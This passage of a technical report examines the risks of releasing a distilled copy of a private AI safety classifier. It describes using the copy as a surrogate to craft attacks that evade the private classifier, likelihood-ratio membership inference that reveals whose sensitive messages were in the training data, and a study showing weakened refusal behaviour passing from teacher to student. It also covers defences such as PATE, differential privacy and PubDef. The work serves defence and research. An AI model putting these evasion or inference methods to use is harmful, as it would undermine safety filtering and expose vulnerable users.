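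Some developers of open models publish intermediate versions for researchers to study. These results are a reason to publish only the final version of a safety classifier. They also complicate the use of short training to protect privacy, because a student that has seen each record fewer times has probably memorised less about it but may be a better surrogate.

### Adversarial training of the student

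In adversarial training, the developer alters training inputs to fool the model and teaches it the right answers for them. The resulting model is harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Fu and colleagues report 87% and 85% accuracy for two such image classifiers, compared with 95% for one trained normally.

A developer can combine this with distillation by training the student to match a robust teacher's answers on the altered inputs. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that students trained this way were more robust than those trained by ordinary distillation from the same kind of teacher, and had decision boundaries that closely followed the teacher's.

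Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, asked why some very robust teachers produce weak students. They altered each training image to fool the student, then showed it to the teacher. They recorded whether the teacher's output was at least as close to its output on a version altered to fool the teacher itself as to its output on the original image.

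| Teacher's accuracy under attack | Student's accuracy under attack | Images on which the student's attack shifted the teacher this far |
|---|---|---|
| 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |
| 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |

The most robust students were those whose adversarial examples also affected their teachers. Lee and Chung therefore gave more weight in training to images for which the attack on the student also made the teacher uncertain. With the teacher in the third row, the student's accuracy under attack rose from about 44% to 50%, and the share in the last column rose from 20% to 33%. The higher accuracy would help a platform that downloads the student, but the higher share might help an attacker.

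A robust teacher's output can shift a long way without its verdict changing, so the last column isn't a transfer rate. Adversarial training can also make a student less like its teacher, as it did for the students of Lukas and colleagues. Their teacher was easy to fool with small changes, so a student had to behave differently from it to resist them. But a student of a robust teacher can become robust by copying it.

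### Trade-offs between the losses

Unless noted otherwise, the table compares each choice with an ordinary independent model. "Measured" means that an experiment described above tested that comparison, usually on images, and "unknown" means that none did. None of these experiments measured membership leakage, which is how exposed a model is to membership inference.

| Choice | Usefulness | Fidelity to the teacher | Transfer | Membership leakage |
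|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Better than soft labels for one safety classifier (measured) | Lower than with soft labels (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Soft labels | Better or worse than label smoothing, depending on the task (measured) | Higher, mainly on the teacher's mistakes (measured) | 4 to 8 points higher (measured) | Unknown |
| Soft labels at a higher temperature | Worse than hard labels for one safety classifier (measured) | Lower than at temperature 1 (measured) | Lower than at temperature 1 against a third network (measured), unknown against the teacher | Unknown |
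| Logit matching | Unknown | Higher on confident verdicts (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Matching a middle layer | Higher (measured) | Less than from matching later layers (measured for colour changes) | 4 to 8 points higher (measured) | Unknown |
| Label smoothing, no teacher | Often higher (measured) | Lower (measured) | Lower (measured) | None through the teacher (inferred) |
| Stopping well before the best version | Lower (measured) | Unknown | Higher (measured) | Lower (inferred) |
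| Adversarial training with a robust teacher | Harder to fool, less accurate on ordinary inputs (measured) | Higher (measured) | Unknown, though the student's attacks can disturb the teacher (measured) | Unknown |

Stopping early most clearly reduces one leak while increasing another, but the choice of training data can have a similar effect. Distilling on the teacher's own training set may pass on fewer of its mistakes, because the teacher has memorised the right answers to those examples, but it exposes the student directly to records that the company may need to protect. Using fresh traffic keeps those records out of the student's training, but it passes on more of the teacher's own judgement and exposes the student to a new set of users' messages.

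Hard labels hide the teacher's margins, which soft labels reveal, but they can also reveal its threshold. If the company labels everything above its production threshold of, say, 0.9 as harmful, the student's boundary at a score of 0.5 will approximate the one the company enforces. Soft labels don't reveal the threshold. A company that prefers hard labels can avoid revealing its production threshold by labelling at a different one, as long as the published classifier still works well enough at that threshold.

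## Can the copy reveal who or what was in the private training data?

A classifier that detects users in crisis has to learn from what people in crisis write. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, point out that such examples come from vulnerable people, who may be identifiable. Other safety classifiers learn from flagged conversations, abuse reports or technical text about weapons.

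An attacker who attempts membership inference already has the record. Confirming that it was in the training data reveals that the company collected it and often how the company labelled it. For example, an employer might have a screenshot of a chat in which an employee seems to describe severe distress. If the employer learns that the chat was used to train a distress classifier, they know that it is real and that the company took it seriously. Some classifiers read several of a user's conversations together, so a successful attack on one of them exposes a longer history.

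Hazardous technical text may not mention anyone, but knowing whether a document was in the training data can still be useful. An attacker with a hundred documents of doubtful quality could use that information to find the ones that a company's experts considered dangerous.

### The likelihood-ratio test

A model is usually more confident about the right label for a record it trained on. Confidence alone is poor evidence of membership, though, because any competent model is confident about an easy record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this by measuring how much training on a particular record changes a model's confidence about it:

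1. The attacker trains many models of the same type as the target on similar data. Half of the training sets include the record and half don't.
2. The attacker notes each model's log-odds for the record's true label.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the models trained with the record and another to the models trained without it.
4. The attacker looks up the target's own log-odds, x, on both curves and divides the two heights:

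Λ = p_in(x) / p_out(x)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the target trained on the record. Here are two messages, for which all the curves have a standard deviation of 1:

| Message | Average log-odds, trained with it | Average log-odds, trained without it | Target's log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous remark | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Obvious threat | 6 | 5.8 | 6 | 1.02 |

The target model is more confident about the threat than about the remark, but so is every other model, so the ratio gives almost no evidence that the threat was in the training data. Models that haven't trained on the remark are rarely as confident about it as the target is, so the ratio is stronger evidence that the target trained on it.

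The attacker names a record as a member if its ratio exceeds some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly names. Carlini and colleagues argue for judging attacks by their TPR at a very low FPR, because average accuracy can hide whether an attack identifies any members reliably. An older attack, which looks for records with a low loss, was right 60% of the time on an image classifier, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the older attack found no members, while the likelihood-ratio test found 8.4% of them.

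The attacker's main work is training the comparison models, of which that experiment used 256. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing whom to investigate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this version's true positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

### Membership after distillation

If a student model never sees its teacher's training records, an attack on the student can't beat the best possible attack on the teacher. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, but it doesn't guarantee that the student leaks nothing about those records. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured how much protection distillation adds. They split each of four datasets into separate parts for the teacher and the student, and trained the students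 on the teachers' soft labels.

They adapted the likelihood-ratio test in two ways. In the first attack, the attacker trains teachers with and without the record, fits the two curves to those teachers and applies the test directly to the student. In the second, the attacker also distills a student from each of these teachers and fits the curves to those students instead. The second attack accounts for whatever distillation removes, but the attacker needs the inputs the real student was trained on.

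Distillation lowered the attacker's average accuracy, but it gave some records almost no protection. The last column compares the second attack with a direct attack on the teacher.

| Dataset | Teacher's records | Student's records | Drop in attack accuracy for the least protected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures) | 30,000 | 14,725 | under 8 points |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 20,000 | 20,000 | under 5 points |
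| Texas100 (hospital records) | 20,000 | 20,000 | under 4 points |

(The fourth dataset, WikiText103, consists of Wikipedia text. There too, many records got little or no protection.)

The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student. A company could therefore test its teacher before releasing a student to get a fair idea of which people the release would put at risk.

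To find out how the information passes from teacher to student, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the teacher's answers to the student's training inputs, without any model's answer for the record itself. For one record, a photograph of a red parrot, the teacher's answers to ten other pictures were enough to infer with 73% accuracy whether the photograph was in the teacher's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others mostly had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as more bird-like.

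The parrot was an unusually exposed record. Across all of CIFAR-10, the indirect attack found about 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, ten times better than guessing but still very few. Attacks on the finished student worked better, even though the student's only information about the teacher came from those same answers. Training apparently combines faint traces from many answers into a signal that is easier to detect.

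When the researchers restored the near-duplicate pictures they had removed from CIFAR-10, records with a near-copy in the student's set became easier to identify. Safety data probably contains many such pairs, because people forward the same threats and spammers reuse their text.

A higher temperature also increased the leak slightly. At an FPR of 0.1%, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the TPR to about a quarter, with little change in the student's accuracy. In the experiments on training losses, a higher temperature made students less similar to their teachers and less useful as surrogates, so a company can't choose a temperature that is best in every respect. An earlier study found that high temperatures reduce the membership leak, but its students also lost accuracy, which may explain the difference.

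Attackers can sometimes influence the training data too. When researchers planted mislabelled records in the teacher's training set, many of the targeted records became easier to identify, and distillation gave those records no extra protection. Such tampering is a realistic concern for any classifier that learns from user reports.

None of this covers the records the student itself trains on, which distillation does little to protect. Even attackers who had to train their own stand-in for the teacher identified up to 1% of the student's training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

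Text models show the same pattern. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on 5,500 instruction-answer examples and used six methods to distill students on another 5,500. One of the strongest attacks separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.98 on a GPT-2 teacher and about 0.68 on its largest student. Averaged over all attacks and methods, the TPR on GPT-2 students was only 6% to 7% at an FPR of 5%, where guessing would give 5%. Smaller students leaked less but were less capable.

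*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) reports that student models in 12 published teacher-student pairs protected members less well than their teachers did. This is weaker evidence because the non-members were documents released after the models, so an attack could have separated old text from new without detecting membership.

### Attacks on safety classifiers

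Hughes and colleagues tested safety classifiers directly. They fine-tuned four language models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, to classify single prompts, long dialogues and sets of conversations from one user. The attacker sees the classifier's scores and has a reference classifier trained on similar but separate data. For each candidate, the attacker subtracts the reference classifier's log-probability for the true label from the target classifier's. This method resembles the likelihood-ratio test but needs less computation because it uses one comparison model instead of hundreds.

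The attack adds a step to choose which candidates to test. A third classifier, also trained on separate data, scores every candidate, and the attacker keeps those whose true label gets the lowest probability. These are the ambiguous cases near the decision boundary. If the target is confident about a message when other classifiers are not, it has probably memorised the label.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack recovered 19% of the conversations that a distress classifier had flagged, 3.5 times the result of existing methods alone, at a false positive rate of 5%. But an appendix lists almost the same rate, 18.9%, for the standard attack on one distress classifier without the selection step, so it isn't clear how much of the 19% comes from selecting ambiguous cases.

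Other results in the paper support the link with the boundary more directly. In all four models, the attack worked best on the tenth of examples the model was least confident about and was close to chance on the tenth it was most confident about. On posts from a depression forum, selecting ambiguous cases raised the attack's AUC from 0.61–0.65 to 0.87, although the selected set had only 20 examples per label. Categories that call for subjective judgement, such as hate speech, generally leaked more than clearly defined ones such as financial crime.

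How much an attacker gains from a 19% TPR depends on how many of the candidates are members. With 1,000 candidates and an FPR of 5%, the attacker can expect:

| Members among the candidates | Members found | Non-members wrongly named | Share of named records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95 | 25 | 79% |
| 100 | 19 | 45 | 30% |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. Someone checking random messages from the internet would face the odds in the last row or worse. But an attacker who already suspects that a particular message was in the data starts with better odds.

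Hughes and colleagues used classifier scores to attack the original classifiers, not distilled copies. The classifiers' training sets were also small (800 examples for the distress classifier), and a model trained on millions of messages may memorise each one less. If distillation affects safety classifiers as it affected the models of Jagielski and colleagues, a published distilled copy would leak less on average than the original, but it might leave a few ambiguous conversations almost as exposed.

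Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, applied the simple, older low-loss attack to two ordinary classifiers of film reviews and got AUCs of 0.56 and 0.58, only slightly better than random guessing (0.5).

### When the teacher sees records that the student doesn't

Some classifiers now write out their reasoning, and developers may distill them as they would a chatbot. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. The teacher may also see a reference answer that the developer withholds from the student. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the student still reveals which reference answers the teacher used.

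The attack has the student model write new answers to a problem and looks for words to which the student assigns a higher probability than any of eight comparison models does. Its AUC averaged 0.875 across 15 student models trained on mathematics, medicine or programming, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. When the earlier attacks used the same newly written answers, the best of them averaged 0.826, so most of the gain came from examining the student's own writing. A version of the attack that used only the text, without probabilities, reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85.

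These students were general language models, and the records at risk were those the developer showed the teacher during distillation, not the teacher's own training data. A similar leak could arise if a company showed moderators' confidential case notes to the teacher while distilling a reasoning classifier. The notes might influence the student's weights even if the company left them out of the student's input.

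### Noise, duplicates and paraphrases

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the scores. Hughes and colleagues found that moderate noise cut the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and lowered classification accuracy by less than one point. More noise lowered the AUC for one model from 0.87 to 0.70.

Adding noise to a published classifier's scores doesn't protect its training data, because anyone with the weights can compute the scores without the noise. Even behind an API, noise gives limited protection. If the service adds fresh noise to every reply, an attacker can remove about 90% of it by sending the same message 100 times and averaging the scores.

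Changes to the training data affect what the released copy reveals. Developers often repeat rare examples because they have too few, and Hughes and colleagues found that this weakened privacy. Including each example twice raised the AUC for boundary cases by 0.11, and including it four times raised it by 0.14. When a language model paraphrased the examples instead, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with no repetition, and accuracy improved. An attacker might reverse some of that drop in AUC by testing several paraphrases of a candidate.

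Deleting the exposed records in advance is difficult. The researchers compared how boundary cases and other examples appear to a language model and found no significant difference, so a filter based on content would probably miss the boundary cases.

Shorter training also helps. Novak and Abusaqer reduced their neural classifier's training from three passes through the data to two, which lowered the AUC from 0.580 to 0.565 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, as with image classifiers, stopping early can produce a better surrogate.

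### Differential privacy

All these defences reduce the leak that a particular attack can find, and a better attack might find more. Differential privacy limits every attack at once. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Suppose the result is a model that would lead an attacker to name the record as a member of the training data. The probability of that result is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data, and its false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. No attack can therefore have a TPR above e^ε × FPR + δ.

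| ε | Highest possible TPR at 5% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At an ε of 8, the privacy guarantee means almost nothing, though real attacks may still fail. Lu and colleagues trained students with an ε of about 8, and their attack on these students did no better than guessing. Training this way reduced the students' improvement from 5 percentage points to 1.7 in mathematics and from 4 points to almost zero in medicine.

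The guarantee usually covers one record, not everything a person contributed. If a user contributed 20 conversations, the ε for all of them together is 20 times as large, so an ε of 0.5 becomes 10. Copies of a message also count as separate records, which is another reason to remove duplicates.

### PATE

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) built differential privacy into distillation in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Their method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), splits the sensitive records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers vote on how to label public, unlabelled examples. PATE adds random noise to the vote counts and gives the student only the winning label for each example.

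Suppose 100 teachers vote on a message, and 83 choose "harmful" while 17 choose "harmless". Each sensitive record is in only one teacher's part of the data, so removing it can change at most one vote, for example making the count 82 to 18. With the noise level that Papernot and colleagues used for their main examples, "harmful" wins 95.1% of the time at 83 to 17 and 94.7% of the time at 82 to 18. Someone who sees the winning label therefore learns almost nothing about whether the record was in the training data.

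The noise is necessary because votes can be close. If "harmful" leads 51 to 49, changing one teacher's vote produces a tie, so a single record could decide the label if there were no noise. With noise, that change only lowers the chance that "harmful" wins from 52.5% to 50%.

Each label weakens the privacy guarantee, adding at most 0.1 to ε at this noise level, so the teachers can't label ten million messages for the student. A standard method of adding up the privacy loss gives an ε of 5.8 for 100 labels and about 26 for 1,000. Papernot and colleagues reduced these totals with a finer analysis, in which a label adds less to ε when the teachers largely agree. Their student classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy at an ε of 2.04, and photographed house numbers with 90.7% accuracy at 8.19. For a safety classifier, the labels that add the most to ε would be those for ambiguous messages,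 on which teachers disagree.

The company publishes the student and keeps the teachers private. As *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) explains, noisy voting protects the sensitive records from people who can only ask questions, but the teachers' weights could still expose those records. The student's weights can't reveal more about the records than the noisy labels did, so the privacy guarantee still holds after publication. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) keeps this structure and likewise limits the number of labels the student receives.

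### A private teacher and separate student data

A company can instead make the teacher differentially private by limiting how far any single record can move the weights during training and adding noise to every update. The same privacy guarantee then covers anything computed from the teacher, so the teacher can label any number of messages without weakening the guarantee.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, tried this on voice recordings. They trained a private teacher on 20,000 recordings to assign each speaker one of three gender labels, one of them rare. They distilled it into a student, the only model they would release, using 5,000 separate recordings. Balanced accuracy is the share of each class that a model labels correctly, averaged over the three classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%.

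| ε | Teacher's balanced accuracy | Student's balanced accuracy | Teacher's most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 39.6% | 44.5% | 93% of predictions |
| 0.12 | 33.3% | 35.4% | 100% of predictions |

Under the stricter guarantee, the teacher gave the same answer every time. A safety classifier could easily fail the same way, because harmful messages are rare in real traffic.

The students did somewhat better than their teachers, but they also learned from the true labels of their own 5,000 recordings. Wen and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on those recordings alone, so the private teacher may have contributed little. The formal privacy guarantee covers only the teacher's 20,000 recordings, not the student's 5,000, so a company copying this design would need public data for the student, or data from people who had agreed to its use.

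### Private records, visible boundary

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record. By design, it still allows the model to learn patterns that thousands of records share, and a classifier's decision boundary reflects those patterns. Removing one example of a threat from a training set of a million barely moves the boundary, so a released copy can match it closely and still satisfy a strict privacy guarantee.

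In PATE, the student learns to mimic the teachers' combined vote, so the weaknesses that all the teachers share reach the published model most reliably. Suppose none of the 100 teachers recognises a certain kind of coded threat. They vote 100 to 0 for "harmless", which is the kind of label that adds least to the privacy loss, and the student learns to make the same mistake.

The noise may make the copy slightly less exact, and PATE hides the size of each majority, so the student learns less about the teachers' confidence than it would from soft labels. But a company can't infer from a small ε that adversarial examples won't transfer, so it has to measure transfer separately.

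### Reconstructing or ranking harmful material

Model inversion reconstructs what a model has learned about a class. Carlini and colleagues distinguish it from attacks that recover individual training examples, because it usually recovers general features of the class. Papernot and colleagues describe a well-known case in which Fredrikson and co-authors (2015) changed an image step by step to raise a classifier's score for one person, which revealed faces from the training data.

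That classifier was a favourable target because each class was a single person, so the typical features of a class added up to a recognisable face. The "harmful" class of a safety classifier covers thousands of unrelated items, so the highest-scoring input may be a meaningless mixture of warning signs. A safety classifier also needs to learn only what separates harmful content from harmless content, so it can recognise dangerous instructions without storing the details that would make them work. Inverting a classifier that reacts to disease names, as several seemed to in LatchBio's test, might yield little more than disease names.

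Image classifiers are a greater concern, because the features that raise the score may be part of the harmful content. Nobody appears to have published a test of inversion on either kind of harm detector.

Someone looking for harmful material could use a published classifier's scores to sort a large collection, or to choose among a generator's outputs, without reconstructing any training data. The scores help only to the extent that they track real danger. In LatchBio's test, Shieldstral's scores would have led such a person away from the real threats.

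## What can a company change to make the two classifiers fail differently?

A company can change the classifier it publishes or the one it keeps. It has to finish the published one before release, but it can retrain the private one at any time, and it knows which model an attacker will study.

### Training the published classifier without the teacher

The company could publish an independent model instead of a student. Developers would start from a different base model, the general-purpose model they train further to make a classifier, and use separate examples with labels from people or from a written policy. The published classifier would then not learn the teacher's mistakes, though it could still make some of the same ones. For example, both classifiers might lack examples of a rare subject because those examples are hard to find.

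There is little evidence on how much accuracy this loses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a small classifier on soft labels from a larger private one, and again on the hard labels that came with their synthetic examples. They report similar performance but give no figures. The image experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues also suggest that the loss may be small, since smoothed labels often worked as well as labels from a teacher model. A company may therefore lose little accuracy by giving up the private classifier's labels. It would probably lose more by giving up its private examples, especially for abuse images and other material with no public substitute.

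The company would also have to choose the training examples without using the teacher. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) study logit-linear selection, in which the teacher writes no training text. Researchers take an existing dataset of paired answers and measure how far a hidden instruction shifts the teacher towards the preferred answer in each pair. A student trained on the pairs with the largest shifts can pick up the instruction's bias. A company that used its private classifier to pick useful public examples might pass on some of that classifier's judgement to the released one in a similar way.

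### Subliminal learning

The best evidence on the choice of base model comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and co-authors (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write number sequences. When they trained a copy of the same model on those numbers, it began to name owls as its favourite animal. Tang, Anand and Paulo note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that Cloud and co-authors found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights.

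Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a version closer to a safety classifier. They trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it some spare outputs that the task didn't use. They then trained a student only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, and tested it on digits.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
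| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. A short calculation explains why the starting point matters so much. Let d be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. While the student still has the starting weights, its spare outputs differ from the teacher's by approximately Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step to close this gap changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. Multiplying that step by d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

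d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever inputs the company uses. This guarantee depends on the approximation, which fails if the two models start far apart.

Later work on language models found that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models on number sequences from teacher models that preferred a certain animal. They then counted the students that were more likely to name that animal than any control student was.

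| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters produced ordinary answers, and a Qwen student trained on them improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points in one setup and 32.5 in another. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), transfer between different models is weaker because the signal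 depends partly on features specific to one model.

Training on soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities for each next word, weakens this protection. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, the preference also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. Changing the base model therefore seems to help mainly when the student is trained only on the teacher's chosen outputs, not on their probabilities.

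Safety behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two chat models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained copies of the original models on the weakened models' answers to harmless prompts. At the stronger settings, the Llama-2 student took on 25% to 32% of its teacher's weakness, and the Qwen2.5 student up to 61%. They didn't test students with a different base model from the teacher's.

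Developers often save computation with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that this method passed on more of a teacher model's hidden traits than training all the weights did. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on named it 87% of the time. More distinct examples also strengthened the transfer, and a company distilling from live traffic has millions of examples.

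None of these studies tested a safety classifier. In the digit experiment, the student learned much less when it matched only one spare output than when it matched five or ten, and a yes/no classifier gives only one number per message. A hidden trait might therefore pass less easily through scores than through hidden states or written reasoning. The results matter most to a company that builds the teacher and student on the same base model and expects to remove a weakness by filtering the training messages. Subliminal learning can't happen if the student uses none of the teacher's outputs, but two classifiers built on the same base could still share weaknesses the base already had.

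### Leaving out the most dangerous categories

A company might publish a classifier that covers harassment and spam but not biological weapons, so that nobody could use it to map the private classifier's decision boundary for weapons. Deleting the weapons examples from the published classifier's training data isn't enough if it still learns from the private classifier's soft labels.

An early experiment in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) shows why. A teacher model learned to recognise all ten digits, and a student model trained on the teacher's probabilities for images of every digit except 3. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After the researchers raised its score for "3" by a fixed amount, it recognised 996, or 98.6%. The student could learn about 3s because the teacher's probabilities indicated which 5s and 8s looked a little like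 one. In the same way, a private classifier might give one chemistry question a 2% chance of breaking the weapons rule and another 30%, and a student trained on those scores would learn roughly where the category begins.

Even facts that follow no pattern can leak through soft labels. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers to memorise random data, then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for part of it. The students could recover some of the labels for the part they had never seen, and in some cases all of them. How many they recovered depended heavily on the temperature.

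If the teacher scores each category separately, the company can drop the weapons score before distilling. A single yes/no score combines all the categories, so the company would instead need human labels or a different teacher that had never learned about weapons. Even without the weapons score, the student could still learn about weapons from the other scores if it shares a starting point with the teacher. In the digit experiment, a student learned a whole task from outputs unrelated to it.

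Leaving categories out of the released classifier hurts the platforms that download it, as LatchBio's test of gpt-oss-safeguard on biology suggests. A platform that needs to filter those categories would have to find another classifier, perhaps through an API for vetted organisations.

### Training the private classifier against public models

The company can also leave the published model as it is and harden the private one. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence against an attacker who can download every public model for a task, run known attacks on those models and submit the results to the private one. Sitawarin and colleagues assume the attacker can't train new models or send long series of queries, and they leave those attacks to other defences such as secret weights, rate limits and monitoring.

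The defender trains the private model in four steps:

1. Sort the public models by how their developers trained them. The groups for CIFAR-10 were ordinary training, two forms of adversarial training, and training on corrupted images.
2. Choose one source model from each group, and replace it if another member of the group produces more damaging attacks.
3. Attack the source models to make several altered versions of every training image.
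4. Train the private model to give the right answer for both the original and the altered images.

For an image x with the correct label y, the simplest version of the loss is

loss = L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y)

where f is the private model, L is the usual classification loss and x′ is an altered version made on a randomly chosen source model. Ordinary adversarial training has to attack the private model again at every step, because its weights keep changing. Here the source models are fixed, so the defender can make all the altered images in advance. For 50 passes through the data, this cuts the training cost roughly in half.

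Sitawarin and colleagues tested the defence with 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models. They report accuracy under the worst of these 264 attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

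The defence worked well against source models and attack methods it hadn't trained on, losing 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. The choice of groups mattered more than the number of models. Leaving out the model trained on corrupted images lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 31.7 points, while using all 24 source models instead of four raised it by only about one.

An attacker with more access does much better. A standard attack using the private model's weights reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another attack, using only 1,000 queries that returned scores, reduced it from 96.1% to 8.8%, while a model with standard adversarial training had 67.3% accuracy under the same attack. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 7 points. A company that trains a private classifier this way therefore shouldn't assume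 it will be robust if published later, when a newer one replaces it.

If a company has published a student classifier, that student is the obvious first source model. The company would freeze and release it, attack it in-house, and train the private classifier on the results. The private classifier would then differ from the version that taught the student wherever attacks on the student had worked. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a single source model wasn't enough for a good defence, so the company should also use some independent public classifiers as source models.

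The plan's main weakness is that it relies on attackers being unable to train models. Anyone with the student's weights can train it further and get a surrogate that the company never attacked. The company could prepare for this by making several such variants itself, but none of the 24 public models was a student of the model under attack, so it isn't known how well a defence built using some variants would work against others. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested only small changes to images. A text version would need altered messages that keep their harmful meaning, and someone would have to check that they do.

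### Penalising aligned gradients

PubDef changes the private model's answers to particular attacks. Another approach changes its gradients, so that moving an input in the direction that lowers the student's score has little effect on the teacher's. *DVERGE* (2020) and *TRS* (2021) do this by training several models together. They were designed for ensembles, in which all the models contribute to the answer, but a company could freeze the student and train only the teacher.

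As Sitawarin and colleagues explain, TRS adds two penalties to the usual loss, one on the cosine between each pair of models' gradients and one on the gradients' length. With one frozen student, a simplified version would be

loss = L(f(x), y) + a |cos θ| + b |g|

where g is the teacher's gradient, θ is its angle to the student's, and a and b set the strength of the penalties.

The second penalty makes the teacher smoother, which it needs because a gradient describes a model only near the starting input. Take a teacher whose gradient has length 2 and whose score is 1 above the threshold. If the curvature is at most c, moving a distance e against the student's gradient lowers the score by at most

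2e cos θ + ½ce²

The shortest distance at which the verdict could flip is where this reaches 1.

| Cosine | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 4.47 |

When curvature is high, reducing the cosine between the teacher's and student's gradients from 0.1 to 0 barely helps, because the teacher's gradient can turn towards the student's as the input changes. Reducing the curvature more than doubles the safe distance at either cosine. However, the company should smooth only the teacher, because a smoother student would be a better surrogate for attacking the teacher.

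DVERGE works on hidden features instead of gradients. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives a simplified version of its loss. For each pair of models, the developer slightly alters an image until the second model's hidden features for it resemble those for a different image. The developer then trains the first model to give the altered image its original label, so the first model learns to ignore changes that mislead the second.

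Neither DVERGE nor TRS did well in the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, when combined with adversarial training, DVERGE kept 59.6% accuracy under the worst attack and TRS kept 66.7%, while the best single model with adversarial training alone kept 68.8%. On CIFAR-100, TRS kept 39.1%, more than the 32.8% of a single adversarially trained model but less than PubDef's 50.8%. The attacks were made on outside models, so the tests don't show how well a teacher would resist attacks made on the one student it was trained to differ from.

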